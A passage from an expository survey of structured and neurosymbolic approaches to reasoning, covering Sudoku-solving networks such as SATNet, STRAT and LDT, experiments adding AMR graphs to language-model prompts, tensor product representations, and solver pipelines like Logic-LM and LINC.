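Here x is the cell's original content, and f and g are small networks that all links and cells share. Training runs the model for 32 steps and compares its predicted digits with the solution after each step. HRM and TRM later made a similar comparison after each round.

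Palm and colleagues trained the network on 180,000 puzzles. They made these from 38,151 puzzles with 17 digits given, the fewest that can determine a unique solution, by filling in up to 17 more digits and renaming the digits. On new puzzles with 17 digits given, the network solved 94.1% after 32 steps and 96.6% after 64. A version with a single step solved none.

The network also received each cell's row and column number but did not use them. When Palm and colleagues set these inputs to zero in the trained network, accuracy was 96.7%. Without these inputs, the network treats rotated and reflected boards alike, because the links between cells form the same pattern in each. Each digit still had its own embedding, so renaming the digits could change the answer.

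It is unclear how much data the links save. In a comparison by Defresne and colleagues, a recurrent transformer without such a graph reached 96.7% accuracy on puzzles of the same kind after training on 180,000 puzzles, so a network can apparently learn the relations itself with that much data. The transformer's accuracy fell to about 77% with 9,000 training puzzles, but the comparison doesn't include a score for Palm and colleagues' network trained on that few.

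Palm and colleagues did not test a wrong graph either, but their design suggests what would happen. All links share the function f and carry no labels. If the designer linked two cells that may hold the same digit, the network could distinguish that link from the others only by the cells' row and column numbers. If the designer left out the box links, the network would again have to work out the boxes from those numbers. When the relations are uncertain, linking every cell to every other is safer, but the network then has to learn which links matter.

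### Finding the relations without a graph

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) takes that safer course, with a network layer that works like a solver but learns its own rules. It represents a Sudoku by 729 true-or-false variables, such as "cell 1 holds a 3". The rules are clauses, which join variables or their negations with "or". For example, "cell 1 does not hold a 3, or cell 2 does not hold a 3" prevents both cells from holding a 3. The layer searches for values that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

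Training needs quantities that can change a little at a time, which true and false cannot. SATNet therefore replaces each variable with an arrow v of length 1 and compares it with a fixed arrow t that stands for "true":

probability of true = arccos(−v · t) / π

The probability is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they point in opposite directions, and 0.5 if they are at a right angle. The solver keeps the arrows for the given digits fixed and rotates the others, one at a time, to the direction that best fits the clauses. Since the final directions vary smoothly with the clause weights, training can adjust those weights to bring the answers closer to the solutions.

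After training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. It scored the same when Wang, Donti and colleagues destroyed the grid's layout by shuffling the 729 inputs in one fixed way. An image network that had solved 15.1% of the ordinary puzzles solved none of the shuffled ones. SATNet had therefore learned the relations between cells without using the layout. The puzzles were easy, though, with an average of 36.2 digits given. Defresne and colleagues found that SATNet solved about 86% of puzzles with 17 digits given.

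SATNet learned to compute the parity of 40 bits from 9,000 examples, a task on which an LSTM did barely better than guessing. But the designer had already supplied the intermediate steps that make parity easy, by building the model as a chain of identical layers that each received one new bit and the result so far.

SATNet also solved 63.2% of puzzles whose digits were handwritten images. The solutions used in training included the given digits, so they served as labels for the images. Defresne and colleagues note that Chang and others (2020) later reported that SATNet was ineffective without those labels.

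### Ten examples and a split embedding

*The Geometry of Logic* (Lopes, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces STRAT, a network with a more general kind of built-in structure. STRAT divides each embedding into a data part, for values such as 12 or 5, and a type part, for roles such as "number" or "minus". Attention uses only the types, as does a gate that then controls how the data changes. For example, the gate can learn to reverse the sign of any number that follows a minus, such as the 5 in 12 + 3 − 5.

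Lopes and colleagues trained 400 copies of each of several versions on ten sums with numbers up to 100, then tested them on numbers from 2,000 to 5,000. In the best versions, 31% of the copies had an average error below 100, which is possible only if the network has roughly learned when to subtract. None of the ordinary transformers managed this, although they received the correct types and STRAT had to learn its own. The split clearly helps, but more than two thirds of the STRAT networks still failed. With only ten examples, success depended heavily on which sums and starting weights a copy got.

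STRAT averaged 93.5% on 11 small datasets, again with ten examples each plus any transformed copies, compared with 67.5% for a transformer trained on the same data. STRAT solved 86.6% of SATNet's Sudoku puzzles, and the transformer solved 27.9%. When the given digits were less evenly spread over the board, STRAT solved 83.8% and the transformer 10.2%.

For these datasets, Lopes and colleagues chose the type encodings in advance for each task. Both networks received the same information, so the comparison is fair. But the encodings and the transformed copies also contain information about the task, so it is misleading to describe the result as learning Sudoku from ten puzzles. For example, an encoding that marked each cell's row, column and box would supply much the same information as Palm and colleagues' links.

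The split also rules out some tasks. In the simple version that learned the sums, the gate does not receive the numbers as input, so it cannot learn to subtract only numbers above 50.

### Learning the rules and leaving the search to a solver

Defresne and colleagues also started from ten puzzles, but they assumed much more. Their model has a table of penalties for each pair of cells, with one entry for each of the 81 digit combinations. A small network with 22,000 weights takes the coordinates of two cells and produces their table. An exact solver then fills in the blanks to minimize the total penalty. A perfect model would give a high penalty to equal digits in two cells of the same row, column or box, and zero to every other combination.

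A natural way to learn the costs is to make the solutions in the training set as probable as possible, where a grid's probability falls exponentially with its total cost. Computing that probability exactly would mean adding up a term for each of the 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid. The pseudo-likelihood avoids this by predicting one cell at a time from all the others:

P(cell i holds v | the rest) = exp(−Cᵢ(v)) / Σ_w exp(−Cᵢ(w))

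Cᵢ(v) is the total cost of pairing digit v in cell i with the actual digits in the other 80 cells. The sum over w has only nine terms, one per digit. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct digit, summed over all cells.

This loss failed completely on Sudoku. Suppose the correct digit in a cell is 5, and there is a 3 elsewhere in its row and another in its column. Training should raise the penalty for a second 3 in both the row and the column. The gradient for each penalty is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to a 3 in this cell, which starts at 1/9, or about 0.11. If the network learns the row rule first and gives each repeated digit in a row a penalty of 10, that probability drops to about 0.000045. The gradient for the column penalty is then about 2,400 times smaller, and the network practically stops learning the column rule.

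In a completed Sudoku grid, a network that has learned only the row rule can still predict every digit, because the other eight digits in the row determine the ninth. A puzzle has many blanks, so the solver needs the column and box rules too. Defresne and colleagues solved this problem by ignoring ten randomly chosen cells each time the network predicts a digit. If the 3 in the row is among them, the row no longer excludes a 3, so learning the column rule helps the network predict the digit. They also penalise all costs slightly, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

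With this change, the model solved all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 given digits after a few minutes of training on 100 puzzles. The same method produced the 100% score from ten Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and their copies. To extract exact rules from the trained Sudoku model, Defresne and colleagues went through combinations from highest cost to lowest. They banned each one that never appeared in the training grids, and stopped when the bans contradicted each other. This recovered all 810 constraints and no false ones, so the model should solve every valid Sudoku. SATNet's rules are much harder to extract. Defresne and colleagues describe an attempt that produced hundreds of thousands of clauses for 9×9 grids, which no solver could handle.

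### How much was left to learn

The network had little to find out, as a simple calculation shows. Two cells that share no row, column or box hold the same digit in at least one in nine randomly shuffled solutions. After 100 independent solutions, there is about a 99% chance that all 2,430 such pairs have matched at least once. Anyone who knew that each pair of cells either must differ or is unrestricted could then find the 810 constraints without a neural network, by listing the pairs that never matched. With only ten solutions, about a quarter of the unrestricted pairs would still look like constraints, so the transformed copies matter much more. Defresne and colleagues also include in their comparison a method without a neural network, by Bessiere and others (2023), which reached 100% from 200 examples.

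The Occam bound discussed earlier also illustrates this point. Specifying which digits each pair of cells may hold takes 3,240 × 81 = 262,440 bits, while specifying an answer for every possible input grid would take around 10⁸³ bits. Defresne and colleagues make a similar argument informally. Their counts are far too small because they multiply where they should raise to a power, but their conclusion is still correct.

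The assumption that every rule can be written as a ban on pairs of values holds for Sudoku but not for all problems. The formula a ∨ b ∨ c rules out only the case in which all three variables are false. Any two of them can be false as long as the third is true, so no ban on pairs of values can express the formula. A designer would have to add helper variables or tables for three variables at a time. The method also works on Futoshiki, a puzzle with "greater than" signs between some cells, because each sign restricts a pair of cells. With 1,000 training grids, nine out of ten runs solved every test puzzle.

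Comparing this 100% with HRM's 55% is fair for someone who only wants solved puzzles and has a solver that suits the task, but not as a measure of how well neural networks learn to reason. A solver given the rules of Sudoku scores 100% without any training examples. Defresne and colleagues' network has to learn only those rules, while HRM also has to learn how to search.

Learning the rules is worthwhile when nobody can write them down, or when the input is not yet in symbols. Defresne and colleagues also trained on 9,000 puzzles with handwritten digits. Their image network read every digit correctly on about 70% of the boards, but the solver used the learned rules to correct many of the mistakes, and the system solved about 93% of the boards.

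### Letting the network guide its own search

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* describes a model, LDT, in which the network does more of the work. LDT keeps a set of candidate digits for each cell. These sets form a lattice, which here means that they can be ordered from "anything is possible" down to "nothing is possible". Each step has three parts:

1. The network estimates how likely each candidate is to be part of a solution, and LDT removes those below about 10%.
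2. The network also estimates whether the board has become impossible. If so, or if a cell has no candidates left, LDT abandons this attempt and starts again.
3. If some cells still have several candidates, LDT picks one of those cells at random and guesses its most likely digit.

Training penalises removing a correct candidate eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong one, because the first mistake ruins an attempt and the second only delays it. The network trains on boards that arise during its own attempts, and the target for each board is the set of digits that still occur in a solution. The search procedure never checks a row, column or box, so the network has to learn the rules and recognise when a guess has gone wrong.

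LDT, which has 800,000 weights and was trained on the usual 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, solved 99.988% of the test puzzles within 1,000 rounds of search. Over three training runs, it gave only four wrong answers in 1.27 million puzzle evaluations. In the rest, it either solved the puzzle or ran out of time without answering, whereas TRM always fills in the whole board. But three quarters of the puzzles were still unsolved after the first round, so search accounts for most of the score.

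Built-in symmetries also account for some of the performance. LDT scored 31.6% when it trained on 1,000 plain Sudoku puzzles, without any transformed copies. With the same training puzzles, randomly transforming the board before each step at test time raised its score to 96.5%. Most of this gain came from the designer's knowledge of Sudoku's symmetries.

Experiments on Snowflake Sudoku separate the network's contribution from that of the search. These puzzles consist of hexagons with six cells each. The cells of a hexagon must all differ, as must the six cells around any point where three hexagons meet. The layout changes from puzzle to puzzle. The table compares LDT with the same network answering in a single pass, and with a network of the same design trained only to predict the solution:

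| Hexagons in training puzzles | Hexagons in test puzzles | LDT with search | LDT's network, single pass | Trained to predict the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 100% | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| 6 to 8 | 9 to 10 | 99.4% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 7 to 10 | 77.2% | 54.0% | 32.6% |

In the first row, with 1,000 training puzzles, LDT's training improved the network itself, and search closed the remaining gap. With 2,000 puzzles, the network trained to predict the solution did slightly better in a single pass than LDT's network (97.6% to 96.8%), so training a network on its own attempts may help only when the training set is small. In the second row, nearly all the gain comes from search. In the third, LDT answered 15.8% of the puzzles incorrectly, so it no longer reliably withheld uncertain answers when the puzzle size changed greatly.

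Search helps only if the network can detect bad guesses. On ARC-AGI, where each task has its own rule, a simple version of LDT reached about 36%, and search did not improve the result. The model's estimates of whether a board had become impossible were too unreliable to identify which guesses to abandon.

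## Adding structured descriptions to a language model's prompt

The methods so far all involve training a network. Someone using a finished language model usually can't change its weights or design, only the prompt, the text it receives. Any structure has to be written into that text, so a tree becomes a string of brackets and labels. The model has to interpret this string using what it learned in pretraining, its original training on large amounts of text and code.

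Researchers have mostly tested structured descriptions on English sentences, adding a formal description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt. This has rarely helped, and the largest reported gains disappeared when another group repeated the experiment. For problems that are already formal, the choice of notation can greatly affect performance, and the most effective notation is often the one most common in the model's training data.

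### A graph of who did what to whom

The description that researchers have tested most is Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which records who did what to whom. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, use the sentence "Her swan song disappointed her fans" as an example. One way to write its AMR is:

```
(d / disappoint-01
    :ARG0 (s / song
        :mod (s2 / swan)
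        :poss (s3 / she))
    :ARG1 (f / fan
        :poss s3))
```

The top line gives the event, and the number in "disappoint-01" indicates which sense of the verb is meant. ARG0 is whatever caused the disappointment, and ARG1 is whoever felt it. The label :mod marks a description, and :poss marks an owner. The code s3 refers to the woman and appears twice because both the song and the fans are hers, so the links form a graph rather than a tree.

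A parser produces the AMR from the sentence, and the one that Jin and colleagues used scores about 83% against AMRs written by people. Earlier, smaller networks trained with AMRs had done better on tasks such as translation and paraphrase detection. Jin and colleagues tested whether AMRs also help a model that nobody has trained to use them. They gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the same questions with and without AMRs:

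| Task | Questions | Score, text only | Change with AMR | Answers helped | Answers hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases | 8,000 | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16.48% | 20.16% |
| Translating English into German | 5,999 | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16.45% | 21.17% |
| Naming the fallacy in an argument | 2,449 | 55.61 | −0.49 | 1.96% | 2.45% |
| Checking claims about protein interactions | 5,000 | 39.65 | −3.87 | 4.84% | 11.66% |
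| Turning a question into a database query | 8,034 | 43.78 | +0.61 | 4.94% | 4.33% |

Only the drops for paraphrases and protein interactions are too large to attribute to chance. Although the overall changes are small, adding AMRs changed the outcome for more than a third of the paraphrase questions. AMRs could be included only for the questions they help if those questions could be identified in advance. Jin and colleagues checked whether any of 143 features of the sentences and their AMRs could identify them, but the strongest correlation they report was only −0.063, for the number of named people, places and organisations. A classifier trained to predict when AMRs help did better than guessing, but was usually wrong when it predicted that an AMR would help.

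Idioms are one clear weakness of AMRs. The AMR for "Her bird song disappointed her fans" differs from the one above by a single word, while the AMR for the real paraphrase, "Her final performance disappointed her fans", is noticeably different. On a set of paraphrase questions about idioms, adding AMRs lowered GPT-4's score from 86.8 to 80.2.

GPT-4 could read the notation. In 50 paraphrase questions that Jin and colleagues checked by hand, it listed the similarities and differences between the two AMRs almost perfectly, but its final answer was consistent with that list only 80% of the time. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they differed in more than the AMR. The prompt with AMRs had GPT-4 compare the graphs before answering, while the prompt without them asked for the answer first and then an explanation.

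Jin and colleagues also tested whether parser errors were the cause, using 131 sentences for which people had written AMRs. The task was to find names, dates and similar items. The handwritten AMRs raised the score by 0.03 points and the parser's AMRs raised it by 1.91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jin and colleagues note that 131 sentences are too few for a reliable comparison, so this is only weak evidence that better parsing would not help.

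### The best notation for a learner and for a fixed model

To explain why a good representation might not help, Jin and colleagues compare the sum "388+12" with the same sum in words, "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve". They split the task into a function g, which turns the input x into a representation, and a function h, which computes the answer y from that representation. With digits, h only has to add, but with words it also has to convert the words into numbers.

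If h still has to be learned, they argue, the best g is the one that leaves the simplest remaining computation:

g* = argmin over g of ( min over h of K(h) )

Here K(h) is the length of the shortest program that computes h. A shorter program usually takes fewer examples to learn, for the same reason that a shorter rule has a lower error bound. A finished language model offers no choice of h, and the one it has makes mistakes. The best g is then whichever leads to the fewest errors on average:

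g*_LLM = argmin over g of E[ error( h_LLM(g(x)), y ) ]

The best representation can differ between the two formulas. Suppose the ten digits were replaced with invented signs. The shortest program for adding would be no longer than before, so a network trained from scratch would learn to add just as easily. A language model would probably do much worse with the new signs, because it has seen many sums in ordinary digits and none in the new signs. AMR is in a similar position because it is rare compared with ordinary English.

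The argument explains how AMR could help a network trained on it and still not help GPT-4. Finding which notation suits a given model requires testing, because the second formula only restates the goal of making few errors.

### Plain English descriptions and further training

If unfamiliar notation is the problem, one can rewrite the structure in plain English or train the model to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *SR-LLM*, on ten language tasks that included the five above. The structures were AMRs, syntax trees of the English sentences, and formulas of first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to the operators of propositional logic.

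For the plain English version, a set of rules turned each link in the structure into a sentence, and GPT-4o mini then improved the wording. For example, the link from "see-01" to "person" became "One person saw something." The table shows how many of the ten tasks improved over the prompt without any added structure, averaged over the three kinds:

| Model | Structure in its own notation | Structure in plain English |
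|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Llama, the weakest of the three models, gained between 0.9 and 4.8 points from the plain English descriptions. This fits the idea that familiar wording matters. But GPT-4o mini was given the original sentence when it polished the descriptions, so Llama may have benefited from a stronger model's paraphrase rather than from the structure. That would also explain why GPT-4o mini gained so little. A good control would be a paraphrase that GPT-4o mini wrote from the original sentence alone.

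Zhang and colleagues also provide better evidence on parser errors. They picked 70 ambiguous or faulty AMRs from each dataset and corrected them. On the five tasks they report, adding the original AMRs lowered GPT-4o mini's scores by 1.7 to 3.1 points, while the corrected ones had effects ranging from a 1.7-point drop to a 1.4-point gain. Parser errors therefore cause some of the harm, but correcting them mostly returned the scores to about what they were without an AMR.

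The largest gains came from further training. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 10,000 examples per task, half of them with added structure. Including the structure in the prompt then raised scores by an average of 11.6 points for AMRs, 6.5 for logical formulas and 2.9 for syntax trees. Before this training, each type of structure had lowered scores by about 3 points. These results seemed to strongly support the argument about learners and fixed models.

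Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and found no such gain. They had to leave out one task because its data were not available. They used the same Llama model as well as Qwen3-8B, tuned the training separately for each condition, and averaged over five runs. Their results for Llama are on the right:

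| Task | Zhang, text only | Zhang, with structure | Nguyen, text only | Nguyen, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Entailment between sentences | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Topic of news articles | 76.5 | 82.6 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Word meanings in context | 67.0 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Names in text | 75.8 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
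| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Protein interactions | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

The original text-only model scored 35.5 on entailment, close to what guessing among three answers would give, while the much smaller BERT gets about 91%. On most tasks, Nguyen and colleagues' text-only model also beat the original model with added structure, so the reported gains probably came from comparison with a badly trained baseline. Across both models and two ways of training, only two of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference, one in each direction, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

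Nguyen and colleagues also tried first training the models to turn AMRs back into sentences. The models became good at this, but it did not help on the other tasks. AMRs also did not help on four tasks that involve longer texts. In a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model, the AMR version was ahead in nine of 18 comparisons.

To find out why AMRs add so little, researchers measured how well a model could predict simple statements about a sentence, such as which league a season belonged to. They used perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the statements better. For Llama without further training, perplexity was 4.42 given the sentence alone, 3.64 with the AMR added, and 3.72 with only the AMR's words added, without the relations between them. About 90% of the improvement therefore came from the words, which suggests that the model already gets the relations from the sentence.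 Inability to read AMRs is a less likely explanation, because the models trained to turn AMRs into sentences showed the same pattern.

Longer texts may be an exception. *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (Raut, Zhu and Pacheco, 2025) tested AMRs with compressed versions of three small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised conversations, adding AMRs raised the similarity between its summaries and human ones from 66% to 76%. However, three worked examples in the prompt raised it to 78% without AMRs, and adding AMRs to those examples gave 79%. Light fine-tuning gave 75% without AMRs and 76% with them. On questions about short passages, with three worked examples, adding AMRs lowered the score from 59% to 52%. For someone writing a prompt, worked examples are better to try first.

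### The same problem in different notations

Most of these tasks are not formal reasoning. AMRs show who did what to whom, which language models are already good at working out. AMR also omits distinctions that logic needs. Raut and colleagues explain that the simplest AMR for "dog" can stand for "a dog", "the dog" or "the dogs". In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the task closest to formal reasoning was LogiQA, a set of reading questions that call for logical reasoning. Adding AMRs lowered accuracy on LogiQA in three of four comparisons and raised it by 1.5 points in the fourth.

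A formula's syntax tree, by contrast, is always exact. The AMR results therefore don't show that marking the structure of a formal problem is useless, and they are even weaker evidence about small networks trained from scratch on trees. But a syntax tree, like an AMR, adds no facts to the input it is computed from, so it can help only if it makes the existing facts easier for the model to use.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, tested this directly by presenting the same logical formulas in four ways. Each formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. The clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ appears in these forms:

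| Format | The clause |
|---|---|
| Mathematical notation | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ |
| DIMACS, the standard input for solvers | `1 -2 3 0` |
| Story | Aquila wants a crunchy chocolate, chewy maple or crunchy ginger cookie |
| Reversed story | Aquila is unhappy only if the chocolate is chewy, the maple crunchy and the ginger chewy |

In DIMACS, a minus sign means "not" and 0 ends the clause. In the stories, "crunchy" stands for true and "chewy" for false.

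All nine models did best with mathematical notation, followed by DIMACS and then the stories. The low scores on the stories are unsurprising, since stories need an extra step of translation. DIMACS has the same structure as mathematical notation and fewer symbols, but when the task was to find a satisfying assignment, it lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, by 9% and 10%. In their written reasoning, both models lost track of the "or". In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had set variable 6 to false and concluded from the clause `-2 -9 6` that 2 and 9 must both be false, when only one of them had to be. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 depended less on the format, and they sometimes rewrote the clauses in mathematical notation before starting. A prompt can ask for that step explicitly.

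Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B by rewarding it for correct answers, using formulas with three to eight variables. They then tested it on formulas with up to 16:

| Format used in training | Accuracy on mathematical notation | Accuracy on stories |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| Mathematical notation | 70.8% | 0.6% |
| Stories | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Both | 64.4% | 10.5% |

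The model learned far more from the mathematical version than from the stories, which fits the idea that learners do best with the notation that leaves them the least to work out. But the comparison somewhat favors the mathematical version, because the model learns from correct answers in this kind of training, and it started with only a third as many on stories. What it learned in one notation also didn't carry over to the other, so anyone who trains a model on formulas should keep using formulas with it.

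Symbols sometimes lower accuracy. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, a 2026 study of questions about personal relations, language models averaged 95.1% when the questions were in English and 79.7% when they were in abstract symbols. People showed a similar drop, from 85.0% to 74.0%. The cookie stories are also in English, but they use "crunchy" and "chewy" in a way no reader has seen before. In both experiments, results were better with the more familiar version.

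The best format can also depend on how many steps the answer takes. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on logical operators that the prompt defined as a truth table, as program code or in English. One example is a made-up operator called BLIF, where "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. The questions applied an operator once, or twice as in "(A BLIF B) BLIF C". Each score comes from 200 questions:

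| Definition of the operator | Times applied | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truth table | twice | 72.5% | 92.5% | 86.5% |
| Code | once | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| Code | twice | 93.5% | 100% | 98% |
| English | once | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| English | twice | 76% | 90.5% | 98.5% |

All three models solved every one-step problem when given the table, since the answer is one of its rows. On two-step problems, they all did better with code than with the table. A format chosen on the easiest problems could therefore work less well than another on harder ones.

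Larger models seem to be less sensitive to format. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested models on the same graph problems in four text formats. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights did best with JSON, but got only 34% right. A model fine-tuned on one format did best on average with that format. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 88% with three of the formats and lower with the fourth, the least common style of code. These experiments did not include the newest models, which may be even less sensitive.

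A language model that reads text receives the two-dimensional grids of ARC-AGI puzzles one row at a time. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) found that GPT did much worse when the cells of an object were not next to each other in the text, as when a vertical bar is split across several rows. The paper therefore recommends describing the objects themselves. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), simply replacing the text with images lowered the scores. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing the grids as text, including lists of coordinates, and chose plain comma-separated rows.

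Trying several formats on the same problems is easy, but small differences take many problems to detect. In Jin and colleagues' paraphrase questions, AMRs hurt more answers than they helped, by 3.7 points. With 200 questions, the standard error of that difference would be 4.3 points, so a test of that size could easily show a gain instead of a loss. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 1,100 questions. A gap of 15 points, like the one between English and abstract symbols, should be detectable with 200.

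## Translating word problems into formal ones

Solvers and tree networks need symbolic input, but many problems are written in ordinary language. Around 2019, researchers trained specialized networks to translate such problems into programs. Today, a general language model usually writes the formulas or code, and a solver finds the answer. The solver cannot correct errors in the translation, and on problems that need little search, current models often do as well by reasoning directly, without a solver.

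### Storing each item with its place

A sum of word embeddings, like an average, is the same for "5 − 3" and "3 − 5". A tensor product representation keeps the order. It multiplies the embedding f of each item, called a filler, with a list of numbers r for the item's place, called a role, and then adds the products:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each product is a matrix that contains every number in f times every number in r. Suppose the embedding of 5 is (1, 2) and that of 3 is (3, 1). Let the role of the number before the minus sign be (1, 1) and that of the number after it (1, −1). The minus sign has the same place in both expressions, so the example leaves it out:

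```
           before        after         total

"5 − 3"     1   1         3  −3         4  −2
            2   2    +    1  −1    =    3   1

"3 − 5"     3   3         1  −1         4   2
            1   1    +    2  −2    =    3  −1
```

The embeddings add up to (4, 3) in both cases, but the matrices differ. Multiplying the matrix by a vector recovers the item in a given place if the vector's dot product is 1 with that place's role and 0 with every other role. For the place before the minus sign, this vector is (½, ½), which takes half the sum of each row. The result is (1, 2), the embedding of 5, for the upper matrix and (3, 1), the embedding of 3, for the lower one. The vector (½, −½) recovers the number after the minus sign in the same way.

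Each item can be recovered exactly if no role is a weighted sum of the others. When each role is a list of two numbers, at most two roles can meet this condition, and longer lists allow more. Long random lists are also nearly at right angles to one another, so a network can use more roles than this limit and still recover each item approximately.

### TP-N2F

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, built a network called TP-N2F on this idea. It reads a problem in English and writes a program, one operation at a time. One problem asks for the length of a train that travels at 50 km per hour and passes a post in 4 seconds. TP-N2F wrote:

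`(multiply, n0, const1000) (divide, #0, const3600) (multiply, n1, #1)`

Here n0 and n1 are the numbers in the question, 50 and 4, while #0 and #1 are the results of earlier operations. The program converts the speed to metres per second and multiplies it by the time, which gives about 55.6 metres.

The encoder, which reads the question, contains two LSTMs. For each word, one LSTM produces a blend of 150 learned fillers and the other a blend of 50 learned roles. The encoder multiplies the two blends and adds up the products for all the words. After training, "increment" and "add" shared a filler, and one role went to words that indicate what to compute, though nobody had specified what the fillers and roles should stand for.

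A small network turns this sum into a starting state for the decoder, which writes the program. For an operation r with arguments a₁ and a₂, the decoder works with a three-dimensional block of numbers:

H = a₁ ⊗ r ⊗ p₁ + a₂ ⊗ r ⊗ p₂

The lists p₁ and p₂ stand for the positions of the arguments, and ⊗ is the same kind of multiplication as before. Reading at position p₁ leaves a₁ ⊗ r, and then reading with a vector for the operation leaves a₁. Chen and colleagues prove that if the readings give the right items, H must equal this sum plus a remainder that the readings ignore, even though the decoder's design doesn't force H into this form.

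They tested TP-N2F on two datasets. One was a set of about 37,000 maths problems that Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, had paired with programs. The other was AlgoLisp, which has 79,000 training problems that ask for short programs in the language Lisp. The AlgoLisp scores below leave out faulty test problems:

| Network | MathQA, program matches exactly | MathQA, answer correct | AlgoLisp, program passes all tests |
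|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline, original version | 59.4% | 51.9% | not tested |
| LSTM baseline, tuned or with attention | 67.0% | 54.0% | 76.8% |
| Structured encoder only | 68.8% | 54.6% | 77.7% |
| Structured decoder only | 68.2% | 54.6% | 84.4% |
| TP-N2F | 71.9% | 56.0% | 93.5% |
| SAPS, with a pre-trained tree decoder | not tested | not tested | 93.0% |

Microsoft Research's *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols* reports a rise from 59% to 72% on MathQA. More than half of that rise came from tuning the baseline. The gain in correct answers over the tuned baseline was only 2 points, but that measure is unreliable because about 30% of MathQA's reference programs give wrong answers.

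Exact matching can mark a program wrong even when its answer is right. For the train problem, the LSTM baseline multiplied 50 by 0.2778 and then by 4. Chen and colleagues list this program as wrong, but it also gives 55.6 metres. On AlgoLisp, the gain over an LSTM was much larger, and most of it depended on the structured decoder. SAPS did almost as well without tensor products, so tensor products are evidently not the only way to get this gain.

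Chen and colleagues trained only on the full datasets, with about 30,000 problems for MathQA, so their results don't show whether tensor products reduce the number of examples a network needs.

Pre-trained language models have since overtaken this approach. They can write formulas after reading a few examples in the prompt, and they can often skip the program altogether. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 94.6% of the maths word problems in the GSM8K dataset by reasoning in English, according to He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*

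### A language model writes and a solver answers

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline that many later systems follow. A language model translates the problem into formulas, a solver works out what follows from them, and a final step puts the result back into words. For example, the model turns "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into two variables with values from 1 to 5 and the constraint `blue_book > yellow_book`. The prompt contains one to five worked translations.

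If the solver could not run the formulas, Logic-LM used the model's own step-by-step reasoning instead. The table gives results for GPT-4:

| Dataset | Step-by-step reasoning | Logic-LM | Share of translations that ran | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (chains of simple rules) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (facts and rules) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
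| FOLIO (logic problems by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

Logic-LM's solver raised accuracy on four datasets but lowered it on PrOntoQA, where every translation ran but about one in six led to a wrong answer. On AR-LSAT, only 32.6% of the translations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the correct answer, so the solver correctly answered 19.6% of the questions. More than half of Logic-LM's correct answers on that test came from the fallback.

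*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), another early system, translates each problem into first-order logic ten times, runs a solver on each translation, and takes the most common answer. With this method, GPT-4 scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points more than with step-by-step reasoning. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5% with *LINC* and 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance.

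Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then answer without a solver. This did not seem to work better than answering directly. The benefit therefore came from the solver's exact deduction, not from having the formulas written out. Similarly, adding structured descriptions to a prompt rarely helped.

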